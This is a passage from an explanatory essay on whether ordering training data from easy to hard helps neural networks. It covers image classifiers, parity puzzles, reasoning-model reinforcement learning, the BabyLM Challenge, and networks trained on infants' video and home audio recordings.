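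I find their evidence stronger than Elman's because they trained more networks and scored each prediction against the grammar's exact probabilities, while Elman relied on estimates from a sample. But these languages have about two dozen words, so neither result settles how children learn.

### Twenty-five thousand networks

Research on image recognition supports Rohde and Plaut's idea that networks learn in their own order. For 142 combinations of network design and training method, Wu and colleagues recorded when each picture in a standard collection was first reliably classified correctly during ordinary shuffled training. Similar networks learned the pictures in a similar order. An easy-first curriculum therefore mostly puts first what a network would have learned first anyway.

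They then trained more than 25,000 networks to measure how much explicit ordering helps. On each of two collections of small photographs, one with ten categories and one with a hundred, they tried 180 pacing functions with each of three orders: easy-first, hard-first and random. They ran each combination three times. Many of these curricula beat the average result of ordinary training, but the best of 540 combinations will look good by luck. So they also ran ordinary training 540 times, grouped the runs in threes and took the best group. No curriculum gave a statistically significant improvement over this fairer baseline. The three orders did about equally well, and random order had the best average on the ten-category collection.

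The result changed when training was short. When the researchers cut the schedule from about a hundred passes through the data to about five, and then to one, easy-first training beat ordinary training, and the gain grew as the time shrank. Hard-first training did not help. With a single pass, even the random order beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from concentrating on fewer pictures. Short training is more relevant to large language models, which see most of their text only a few times, but whether sorting the text from easy to hard helps has to be tested on text.

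Easy-first training also won by a wide margin when the researchers gave 20 to 80 per cent of the pictures wrong labels. A mislabelled picture is hard for a network to learn, so it comes last in the training order. At 20 and 60 per cent, the best pacing functions never brought the mislabelled pictures in, which is closer to discarding bad data than to teaching in stages. Bengio and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind in 2009, when a simple classifier made 16.3 per cent errors after training only on clean examples and 17.1 per cent after training on all of them.

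The pattern held on a larger collection of food photographs. But all of these experiments involved classifying pictures, and Wu and colleagues warn against extending the results to very different tasks.

### A puzzle in which order matters

In some tasks, a network has almost nothing to learn from until someone changes the training examples. *Parity* is the standard case. Each input is a row of d bits, which are +1 or −1. The answer y is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which ones. If d is 100 and k is 5, there are about 75 million possible sets of five.

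When every bit is +1 or −1 with equal chance, a guess that contains four of the five right bits does no better than a coin toss, so a learner gets no sign that it is close. Specialised algorithms can still solve the puzzle efficiently, but *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) explains that it is hard for gradient descent and other methods that improve step by step.

Now suppose the bits are biased, so that each has an average value of m. With m = 0.5, a bit is +1 three times out of four. At the start of training, the change to the weight on bit x_i depends, to a first approximation, on the average of y × x_i, which measures how closely the bit and the answer agree.

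If x_i is one of the hidden bits, it appears twice in the product, once in y and once by itself. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, it cancels out, and k − 1 independent bits remain. Their average product is m^(k−1). If x_i is not a hidden bit, nothing cancels, and the product contains k + 1 independent bits, with an average of m^(k+1). For k = 5 this gives:

| Average value of each bit, m | Hidden bit, m⁴ | Other bit, m⁶ | Gap |
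|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 | 0.0037 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 |
| 0.8 | 0.4096 | 0.2621 | 0.1475 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With unbiased bits, both averages are zero, so they don't reveal the hidden bits. With m = 0.5, the averages differ by 0.0469, which is easy to detect over 40,000 examples because chance moves each average by only about 0.005. The difference is largest when m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is a bias of about 0.82 for five hidden bits. It falls to zero again at m = 1, where the examples are too easy to teach anything because every one is the same row of +1s.

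Biased examples therefore help the network find the hidden bits. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains that the first layer finds them during this phase, and the next layer can then fit the answer. With five bits there are only 32 cases to fit. After that the network can move to unbiased examples. The paper turns this into a general curriculum that starts with inputs close to one fixed pattern and gradually allows inputs further away.

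This procedure meets the 2009 definition exactly. With m = 0.5, each −1 in a row cuts its weight to a third, and as the bias fades all the weights rise to 1. But no single row is easier than another, because multiplying five bits is the same work whatever their signs. The early lessons are easy because of the mixture of rows, which a method that scores examples one at a time, as the picture scores do, could miss.

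Elman had described how starting small can go wrong on XOR, the smallest parity puzzle, which gives 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the trainer holds back the case where both inputs are 1, the network learns OR, which gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1. OR fits every example the network has seen, and Elman reported that the network usually could not recover when the missing case arrived. Biased examples avoid this problem because every combination of the hidden bits still appears, though some less often. So an early lesson should leave out as few as possible of the examples that would expose a wrong rule.

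### Practice problems for reasoning models

Developers now face a difficulty similar to parity when they train *reasoning models*, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable relative to the failed ones. If all the attempts fail, there is nothing to compare. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail all eight of eight attempts 99 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem half the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to expect that training should begin with easy problems, or at least include some that the model can already solve.

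*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this expectation. Its method sorts problems into difficulty levels and draws them at random, favouring the easy levels at first and gradually shifting towards the hard ones. The paper reports consistent improvement, especially on hard problems and on problems unlike those in training, and credits the trivial and easy problems with building core skills. The results on unfamiliar problems matter most for a claim about sturdiness, which most experiments on ordering don't test. However, the models were small, with 1.5 to 3 billion weights according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025).

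A later result is less favourable. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on logic problems in three blocks, from easy to hard or from hard to easy, and compared both with an even mixture of all levels. Easy-first training did better on the hard problems and hard-first training on the easy ones, but neither matched the mixture overall. Each order favoured the problems taught last, which looks like forgetting. Mixing in 20 per cent of earlier problems helped mostly on the easier ones, which fits that explanation.

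The two results are compatible, since an easy-first order helped with hard problems in both. The 2025 method shifts its odds gradually, while the 2026 experiment moved from one block to the next, which makes forgetting more likely. An even mixture includes easy problems from the start, so the model gets some useful rewards without a schedule. Having easy problems in the training set may matter more than having them first. Another approach is to keep choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, so that its own results set the curriculum.

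Results are just as mixed when models are trained to reason without reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) ordered the same training problems by five kinds of difficulty measure, both easy-first and hard-first, with the same amount of training. No order was best in every case. Stronger models gained from easy-first training on simpler tasks, while hard-first training often worked better for weaker models and on harder tasks.

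The problem may be the difficulty scores. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and Tang (2026) measured difficulty with a series of increasingly able models and kept only the problems that became steadily easier as the models improved. Of the strategies they tried, training on these problems from easy to hard was the most efficient way to raise a model to the next level of ability. This fits the parity puzzle, where a lesson helps only if it contains something the particular learner can use.

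Order may also affect how smoothly training goes. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned language models to design neural networks and compared a curriculum with a random order. The best scores were statistically indistinguishable at three of five steps, and the curriculum had a clear advantage at only one. But results with the random order varied much more from pass to pass, and after one pass the model produced no working design in fifteen attempts, which never happened with the curriculum. A single collapse in such small samples is weak evidence, but unstable training does make it harder for a developer to decide when to stop.

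## Do language models learn more from a childlike course of reading?

Wu and colleagues warned against applying their results on pictures to other tasks, so the order of reading has to be tested on text. The largest set of such experiments comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model from scratch on no more words than a child might encounter while growing up, and the organisers score all the models on the same tests.

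*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains how the organisers set the limit on training text. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, and the organisers rounded this up to 100 million. A smaller track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in its first two to five years. Llama 2, a large model Meta released in 2023, was trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about twenty thousand times the larger limit.

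The text that the organisers supplied in 2023 was similar in amount to the language a child encounters, but only partly similar in kind. About 56 per cent of it was speech, mostly from film subtitles, and about 40 per cent was meant for children or suitable for them. Only 4 million of the 98 million words were speech addressed to children, because researchers had transcribed fewer than 10 million words of such speech.

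### What the tests measure

Half of the 2023 score came from grammar. The main test, BLiMP, is made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Another 30 per cent came from GLUE, a set of tasks on understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The small models did no better than chance when the organisers tested them on these tasks directly, so entrants first fine-tuned their models on examples of each task.

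The remaining 20 per cent came from a test called MSGS, the closest the challenge has come to measuring sturdiness. The model first trains on labelled sentences in which a grammatical rule and a superficial rule always agree. For example, every sentence with an adjective contains "the", and no sentence without one does. The model then has to label sentences such as "A big dog barked", where the rules disagree. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one.

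By 2025 the organisers had dropped MSGS and added tests of simple world knowledge, of tracking which object is in which box, and of whether the same words are difficult for a model as for human readers.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) relays the objection that the sentence pairs are a less demanding test than the one linguists give people, who can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it.

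### What won, and what didn't

In the first round, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, making it the most popular approach. Some sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity. Others ordered whole sources by difficulty or gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most attempts gave no consistent improvement. One team tested many kinds of curriculum against careful controls, found none that helped across the tests, and won a prize for a useful negative result.

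The Contextualizer, which Warstadt and colleagues class with the curricula, did very well, but its training did not go from easy to hard. It trained on one source at a time and changed the order of the sources at random on every pass. It also joined chunks of text in forty different combinations, which gave it as many training samples from 100 million words as it would have had from 4 billion. This worked better than going through the same samples forty times, so the recombining probably explains much of its success.

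ELC-BERT, which won both text-only tracks, had a different network design, in which each layer received a weighted mix of the outputs of all the layers before it. With 100 million words it scored 0.74 overall, against 0.60 for the organisers' best baseline and 0.71 for Llama 2. Its lead over Llama 2 came from MSGS, where it scored 0.47 against 0.26, while Llama 2 was better at the understanding tasks. But ELC-BERT went through its text more than 450 times, some 45 billion words in all, and a child can't do anything similar. Models of this type learn by filling in hidden words, and each pass hides different ones, which may be why they can benefit from so much repetition.

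In the second round, too, putting text in order by hand did not consistently improve performance, according to Bazin and colleagues, who cite *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The winner, GPT-BERT, learned both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next one. Bazin and colleagues report that only a third of its text came from the BabyLM collection. The rest was web pages chosen for their educational value and textbook-like material written by another language model, so only about a tenth of its words came from speech to children.

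In 2025 the organisers capped training at about ten passes through the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that curricula were again the most popular approach and that new training objectives and network designs again did best. The winner on language tasks in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4, while the previous year's GPT-BERT, retrained under the new cap, scored up to 63.0. In the 10-million-word track the winner scored 58.3, a point above the best GPT-BERT baseline.

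Both of those winners did use a kind of ordering, though. They hid words that were currently hard for the model more often than easy ones. Bazin and colleagues regard this as a curriculum driven by the model itself. It favours difficult material, which is the reverse of starting small.

The results of the fourth BabyLM round are due at a workshop in late October 2026. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. They closed the tracks for learning from images and from a teacher model, which had attracted few entries and had not outperformed training on plain text. They also cleaned the supplied text after a study found it more toxic and hateful than the data used to train much larger models.

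Early results from 2026 fit the pattern. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn for themselves how to cut words into pieces. On tests where guessing scores about 43, one such model averaged 53.74, compared with 49.40 for the same design with fixed pieces. A second design gained only 0.2 points. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Chinese competition in which the winning model also had to predict pinyin, the spelling of Chinese words in Roman letters. Pinyin gives the model information about the sound of the language, which a child also gets, but through the training objective rather than the order of the lessons.

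*The BabyLM Challenge* (The Transmitter, 2025), by a researcher whose group entered the challenge in 2024, is more hopeful. It argues that borrowing some ideas from how humans learn language can help, as can recombining data in new ways. The Contextualizer is good evidence for recombining data, but the evidence for copying the order in which children learn is much weaker.

### Orders made by people and orders taken from a model

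A sentence that is hard for a child may be easy for a network, which could explain why the hand-made orders failed. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* by taking their measure of difficulty from a model. They trained a model on 10 million words in random order and saved a copy after each of ten passes. For each copy, they then calculated how much each document would help it with all the others.

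Training on a document z nudges the weights in a certain direction, g(z). The document's influence is the average of

cos(g(z), g(z′))

over the other documents z′ in the collection. The cosine is 1 if two documents push the weights the same way, 0 if the pushes are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. A typical document therefore scores high and an oddity scores low.

They built ten orders from these scores. They compared these with random order and with orders based on three human measures: source difficulty, word variety and word rarity. They ran the comparison on two network designs, RoBERTa and Llama, and on three versions of the text. The table gives average accuracy for one of the better orders, which runs from low influence to high on each pass.

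| Design and text | Random order | Influence order | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, standard text | 46.6 | 55.3 | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa, sources balanced | 51.2 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa, sources and lengths balanced | 49.2 | 53.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama, standard text | 54.1 | 55.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama, sources balanced | 53.6 | 56.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama, sources and lengths balanced | 52.3 | 52.7 | 0.4 |

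These gains are much bigger than most in the BabyLM rounds, but there are reasons for caution. RoBERTa gained most and started weakest, so the new order may partly have made up for a poor training setup. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, 84 in all, and Wu and colleagues had shown that the best of many curricula can look good by luck. Schoenegger's team also could not establish whether rising or falling influence worked better. If an order works about as well in reverse, its success can't come from putting easy things first.

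The hand-made order also worked in some cases. It began with speech to children, moved through conversation, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, and ended with books. For RoBERTa on the standard text it gained 11.77 points, more than the influence order in the table. But across all the designs and texts, orders of this type did worse than those that covered the whole collection on every pass. A model that sees speech to children only in the first two passes may forget what it learned from it by the end of training.

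Bazin and colleagues accept that orders driven by a model can make a real difference, but object that they may not be psychologically plausible. To use an influence order, a child would need an identical twin who had already read the whole library ten times, so that a teacher could examine the twin and arrange the books. Parents do adapt to what a child can manage, so an order that depends on the learner can still be childlike, but parents respond to what the child does at the time. Hiding the words that the model finds hard at that moment is closer to what parents do, though few parents would concentrate on the hardest words.

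### Speech addressed to children

In 2024 Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank tested whether the short, repetitive sentences that adults speak to small children make especially good training text. They trained small models on 29 million words of English speech to children, and others on the same amount of text from film subtitles, Wikipedia or the BabyLM mixture. They concluded that speech to children was not uniquely valuable. Ordering the conversations by the child's age made no real difference, although the order of sentences within a conversation did.

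Studies disagree partly because they test different things. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compared training texts in French and English and found that Wikipedia was better for tasks on meaning, while speech to children improved grammatical judgments when the model learned only one language. This held in three network designs. Bazin and colleagues reviewed several other studies, including two that compared child-oriented text with equal amounts of Wikipedia, one using 4.3 million words and the other 50 million. They judged the effect of child-oriented text on grammar tests to be limited and mixed.

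This is weaker evidence about children than it looks, because a transcript leaves out much of what a parent provides. A child who can see the dog can learn from "Look, he's got your shoe", but a network given only the words can learn very little from it.

### The stages of a large model

Developers of large models do train them in stages, for reasons that have little to do with childhood. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is a good example because the institute, a non-profit in Seattle, also published the training data and the intermediate versions. Its reasoning model went through five stages:

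1. Pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, in shuffled order.
2. Mid-training on about 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question-answering.
3. Training on about 50 billion tokens that included much longer documents.
4. Fine-tuning, first on worked answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.
5. Reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check.

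This is somewhat like schooling, in that general reading comes before special subjects, and exercises with marks come last, when the pupil can already get some of them right.

Olmo 3's training stages go from broad to narrow material rather than from easy to hard. Pretraining supplies about 97 per cent of the tokens in the first three stages, and its first batch might contain a recipe, a court judgment and a page about genetics. Olmo 3 also trains on trillions of tokens before anyone trains it to hold a conversation, whereas a child talks for years before it reads.

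Developers have practical reasons for this arrangement. A model's weights reflect its most recent training most strongly, as in the logic problems of *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. Good mathematical text is scarce and would be heavily diluted among 6 trillion tokens. A team can repeat a stage of 100 billion tokens several times to find a good mixture, but repeating all of pretraining would be impractical. To measure how much the order itself contributes, developers would have to train a second model with the mid-training data spread evenly through pretraining and compare the two.

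### From 100 million words to trillions

The BabyLM results may not apply to models of this size. The first two rounds allowed hundreds of passes through the text, whereas the experiments on pictures found that starting with easy examples helped when training was very short, as it is for a large model. The competition may therefore have tested for this benefit under the conditions where it was least likely to appear.

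Small models also lack abilities that a curriculum might affect. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits required for learning from examples in a prompt appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. BabyLM entries have been capped at one billion words since 2025, so they cannot show whether a better order would make those circuits appear earlier.

Commercial practice offers a little evidence that sorting text from easy to hard doesn't help much. Companies that spend vast sums on pretraining would have good reason to sort their text this way if it helped, but as far as published recipes show, they mostly shuffle it. They may never have tried the right order, and they don't publish everything. Still, I would expect a large gain from simple sorting to have become public by now.

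Language models don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. After training on 100 million, the best models of 2023 came within about three points of people on BLiMP, a grammar test. But in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, the models trained on 100 million words scored between 52 and 55 per cent on a test of world knowledge where guessing gives 50. A twelve-year-old who has heard no more words than that knows far more about how things behave, and learned much of it by watching and handling them.

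## What can a network learn from what a child sees and hears?

A twelve-year-old has spent about 50,000 waking hours looking at things, and a collection of 100 million words contains almost none of that experience. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this is one reason language models understand the physical world less well than children do. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data, and he supports the idea with an estimate of how much a small child sees.

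### A hundred trillion bytes

The estimate begins with the optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain. Each has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumes that a fibre carries about one byte a second, so the two nerves together carry 2 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. The child has therefore taken in

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes,

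a little over a hundred trillion. Olmo 3 read about 6 trillion tokens in pretraining, which at four bytes a token is 2.4 × 10^13 bytes. By this count a four-year-old has seen nearly five times as much as the model read.

But the count measures how much data the nerves can carry, not how much the child can learn from it. One second of staring at a blank wall counts for 2 megabytes, as much as three or four novels. A child also sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next. LeCun regards this repetition as an advantage, because a network that learns by prediction needs data in which one part gives clues about another. His point is fair, but it doesn't establish how many bytes of sight are worth one byte of text.

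The estimate also leaves out hearing and touch, the child's control over where it looks, and whatever evolution has built into the brain before birth. The biggest difficulty is that children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. Turing made much the same point about Helen Keller. So a large volume of visual data can't be necessary for intelligence, although it might still help a network that lacks a child's other advantages.

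### Cameras on heads and in kitchens

To test this, researchers need recordings of what children see and hear. *Infant-perspective video* is footage from a camera worn on a young child's head. The best-known collection, SAYCam, contains roughly two hours of video a week from three children between six months and about two and a half years old. The newer BabyView collection has higher-resolution video from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old.

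The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University recorded homes instead. Researchers put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with 17 infants and left them running for 12 to 14 hours a day from February 2022 to May 2025 (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). Families had two weeks to delete anything before processing began. Their 101 requests removed 297 hours of recordings, and each child may delete everything at eighteen.

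| Collection | Children | Recordings | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3 | about 400 hours | the child's head |
| BabyView | 31 | 863 hours | the child's head |
| First 1,000 Days | 17 | about 1.18 million hours | fixed points in the rooms |

The last total counts each of 132 devices separately, so it overstates how much family life was recorded. Fifteen homes recording for about twelve hours a day over some 944 days comes to roughly 170,000 hours. The fixed cameras film the child from outside, so they are a poor guide to what the child is looking at, but they offer more continuity than BabyView, which averages only 28 hours per child. Raviv and colleagues found that each household has its own stable vocabulary, which occasional recordings fail to capture.

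### Learning to see

In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, of New York University, tested how much a network can learn from one child's view without any words. They trained networks on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from a single SAYCam child. In a common method for learning without labels, the network receives two altered copies of the same frame, perhaps cropped and recoloured differently, and learns to describe both with the same list of numbers. To do this, it has to ignore differences in colour and position and represent what is in the picture.

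Orhan and Lake then tested the trained networks on standard tasks such as sorting photographs into categories. On average, the best network trained on a child's footage scored about 70 per cent as high as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs from the web. Guessing would score very low on such tests, for example 0.1 per cent on ImageNet's thousand categories. Results were very similar with footage from the other two children. The networks also learned roughly where objects were in a picture, but they focused less on the objects than networks trained on ImageNet do.

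This is good evidence that ordinary footage from a camera on a child's head is enough for a network to learn general-purpose vision, since 200 hours is little more than 1 per cent of a four-year-old's waking life. It doesn't show that the network has learned what anything is called, because in tests like these researchers add a simple classifier and train it on pictures that people have labelled.

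Neither the child-trained nor the ImageNet-trained networks in that comparison depended on age order. In 2023, Saber Sheybani and colleagues, mostly at Indiana University, studied the effect of age order by training several kinds of network on infants' head-camera footage, grouped by age and presented in different orders. Networks that started with the youngest infants' footage did best on later tests. The researchers traced the benefit to that footage being slow and simple. A baby who can't crawl looks at the same few things for a long time, while an older one moves around and sees a faster, more varied stream.

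Here a childlike order helped, unlike most of the orders tried for text in the BabyLM Challenge. One explanation is that a slow stream makes it easier to learn which changes matter, much as Bengio and colleagues thought easy examples might smooth a learning problem. But the youngest infants' footage also gave the strongest learning signal, so some of the gain may come from better material rather than its order. The experiment also does not show whether a poor start would do damage that later footage could not repair.

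### Eight homes, eight networks

The Princeton recordings let researchers try something closer to a whole upbringing, in sound alone. For *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues trained a separate network on the speech recorded around each of eight children. Each network began with random weights and had two main parts. The *encoder* cut the sound into 20-millisecond slices and learned to give each slice one of 512 labels. The *decoder* learned to predict the next label from the ones before it. The researchers held back the decoder's learning at first so the encoder could settle on a stable set of sounds.

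They arranged the training in simulated days:

1. The network heard a day's worth of speech, in the order in which the family had spoken it. This amounted to two hours a day in the early months and rose to eight hours by 14 months.
2. At the end of the day came *replay*, which means training again on stored past experience. The program drew stretches of speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely, until it had as much as the day itself had supplied. It did this 24 or more times.
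3. At the end of each week, the researchers tested the network on the following week's speech, which it had not yet heard.

A simulated upbringing of 30 months took 42 hours on one computer chip.

The networks found the sounds of English reliably. After about 15 months, the network for a child the researchers call Coral had labels that matched 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. The missing one, the middle sound of "measure", was too rare in her home. The eight networks found 37.5 sounds on average, and the worst, which had less speech to train on, found 36.

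Words came next. The researchers counted a word as learned once a network had confidently predicted at least 90 per cent of the word's length on 15 occasions. They compared each network's progress with monthly reports from the child's carers on 649 words from a standard checklist. Coral understood 97 of them at twelve months, and her network's vocabulary grew at a similar rate. On average, each network reached the same points on the vocabulary growth curve within 22 days of its child. The networks also learned thousands of words not on the checklist.

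Coral's network needed repeated exposure to the same speech. Her home supplied about 10 million words a year, yet the network struggled to learn words after one exposure, or even five. It learned well with 25 to 30, and more added little. The amount of speech mattered too. A network that received 10 per cent of the speech learned none of the checklist words by 24 months, and one that received 30 per cent, about 2.6 hours a day, learned only 80. A network that received 70 per cent learned roughly nine-tenths as many words as one that received all of it.

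Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, a Russian news report on the study's publication in *Science*, presents the replay result as support for existing ideas about memory. Sleeping brains do appear to replay recent experience, and replay is a sensible remedy for the forgetting that affected reasoning models trained in blocks. But there is a duller explanation for at least part of the effect. The researchers calculated the number of times a network had adjusted its weights by a given age as

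S = H × X × U

where H is the hours of speech so far, X the number of exposures and U the adjustments made per hour of speech. Their encoder needed about 100,000 adjustments to settle, and they chose U so that it reached this number at about the age when the child understood 50 words. If a network set up for 25 exposures gets only one, and U stays the same, it has made 4,000 adjustments by that age. It would probably fail for lack of practice, whatever the merits of revisiting old experience. The researchers also found that raising the number of adjustments per hour made networks learn words sooner, which fits this reading.

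The result with 30 per cent of the speech has a similar weakness, because fewer hours also mean fewer adjustments to the network. Real children also learn to talk from even less speech. The BabyLM organisers estimate that a child at the low end hears about a fifth as much as Coral, and her network would have learned next to nothing from that amount. Different settings might work better for a quieter home, but for now the steep decline seems to reflect how these networks learn more than how children do.

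### How close was the match?

The 22-day match is the study's most striking number, but it needs the most care because the researchers fitted three settings separately to each child. They based two of them on points from the child's curve, which the network was supposed to match. The adjustment rate came from the age at which the child understood 50 words, and the point at which the decoder began learning in earnest came from the age at which the child knew about half the checklist. They then chose the number of exposures, from 25, 30, 35 or 40, that brought the network's curve closest to the child's.

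The steepness of the curves is a fairer test, since no setting came directly from it. The networks began learning words slightly late and then learned faster, so they only partly reproduced the differences in steepness between children. A stricter test would fit the settings on a child's first year and predict the second, or use one family's settings for all eight.

The children's curves are also partly estimates. Carers' reports of which words a child understood stopped at 16 months, and the researchers extended each curve from there, with a fixed ceiling of 649 words. Coral's extended curve reaches 632 words at age two. According to Scientific American, most two-year-olds understand about 300, so either Coral learned unusually quickly or her extended curve is too high.

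The speech used to train the networks was also easier to process than what a baby hears. Because the home recordings contained echoes, background noise and people talking over each other, the researchers transcribed them automatically and had a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts. The synthesiser used eight female voices for each home, including one modelled on the mother's that spoke 30 per cent of the material. A synthesiser pronounces words much more consistently than a family does, so the sounds are easier to sort. The exaggerated melody of speech to babies might have helped the networks, but the process removed it. Although each network started with no knowledge of language, the transcriber and synthesiser that prepared its training material were both products of bulk training.

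The networks also learned something narrower than what the checklist measures. A carer who ticks "ball" means that the child knows what a ball is. A network that has learned "ball" can only predict how the rest of the word will sound, which is about as much as the robot DeeChee learned.

The finding about speech sounds survives most of these objections. All eight networks found nearly all the sounds of English in clean speech from one household each, without being told which sounds English uses. But the study lacks an experiment needed for a comparison with bulk training. Its main comparisons varied the amount of speech, the amount of replay and the rate of adjustment, but not the order of the days. Training a network on Coral's days in shuffled order, with the same number of exposures, would show whether hearing them in sequence helped at all.

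### Which thing is the ball?

To learn what words mean, a network needs to connect them with something else, such as sight. Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues tried this in 2024 with SAYCam footage from a child called Sam, who lived in Australia. According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), the 61 hours of video were recorded between the ages of six months and just over two years and covered about 1 per cent of Sam's waking time. The researchers paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 things people around him said.

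A network of this kind turns each frame into a list of numbers v and each utterance into a list c. It compares the two lists by their cosine, as Schoenegger and colleagues did with documents. Training then works like a multiple-choice test. For frame i, the network gives utterance i, the one actually spoken at that moment, the probability

exp(cos(v_i, c_i)/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(cos(v_i, c_j)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch and τ is a small number that exaggerates differences between cosines. Training raises this probability, which pulls true pairs together and pushes the others apart. If Sam often sees a ball when someone says "ball", the word and the sight end up with similar numbers.

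Often Sam isn't looking at what his parent is talking about. In one frame he looks at a shape sorter while a parent says, "You like the string." Nothing marks this pair as misleading for the network, so its learning depends on the misleading pairs cancelling out.

The researchers tested the network by showing it four pictures from Sam's footage and having it pick the one that matched a word. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, it was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored only a few points higher on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of frames and utterances before training, the score fell to about chance, so the network was learning from words and sights that occurred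 together, not from some flaw in the test.

The network did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. When asked to match the words to generic images, such as a plain apple, it was right about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It recognised words such as "car" and "crib" well but had trouble with "room" and "toy", whose examples vary more.

Vong and Lake's result counts against the view that children need inborn, language-specific machinery to learn any words. It is weaker evidence about how Sam learned, because the network was trained on 600,000 still frames and transcripts with the words already separated, and could go through them as many times as it needed.

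### More footage, worse results

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which opens with Turing's words about simulating the child's mind, tests whether the method works more generally. The researchers trained networks on the 863 hours of BabyView, fourteen times as much footage as Vong's team used, but their results were close to chance.

They began by measuring how well words and sights match. For each collection they used an existing network, trained on web pictures, to compute the cosine between every utterance and the frame that accompanied it. They did the same after shuffling the utterances at random. The alignment score measures how different the two sets of cosines are. It is 0 if the true pairs look just like random ones and 1 if the two sets don't overlap.

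| Collection | Alignment | Score of network trained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 |
| Adults wearing cameras | 0.017 | 50.8 |
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6 |

The scores come from a test of about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, with words taken from each network's own training material. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The four networks had similar amounts of data and learned in much the same way as Vong's. A second design, which learned by writing captions, scored 50.5 per cent after training on BabyView and 61.9 per cent after training on captioned photographs.

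Lin and colleagues also used the captioned photographs to test alignment by itself, giving a growing share of them the wrong captions and changing nothing else. The score fell from 66.5 per cent to 65.9 with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6 with half, 61.2 with three-quarters and 48.8 with all of them. This is strong evidence that mismatched words harm learning, but the method tolerates many mismatches, since a quarter of the right captions was enough for most of the gain over guessing. Baby footage must be even more mismatched, or have other faults too, such as blurred pictures and utterances that average only five words.

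The alignment measure may exaggerate the problem. A network trained on tidy web pictures might fail to recognise half a toy in a blurred frame, and so miss a match. A second network, designed for video, gave BabyView a score of 0.059, about five times the first network's score, but it gave the captioned photographs 0.969. The measure also compares words only with what is in view at the time. If a mother says "Where's your shoe?" and then fetches it, she gives her child a useful lesson, but the measure counts it as a mismatch.

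### Two results that fit together

Much of the apparent contradiction between the 2024 success and the 2026 failure comes from the tests. Scores on tests with different chance levels are easier to compare as a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. Sam's network scored 62 per cent on his own footage, where guessing would score 25 per cent, so it covered (62 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 49 per cent, of that distance.

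| Training material | Test | Share of the distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's footage | Words with pictures from his own footage | 49 |
| Sam's footage | Words with generic pictures | 13 |
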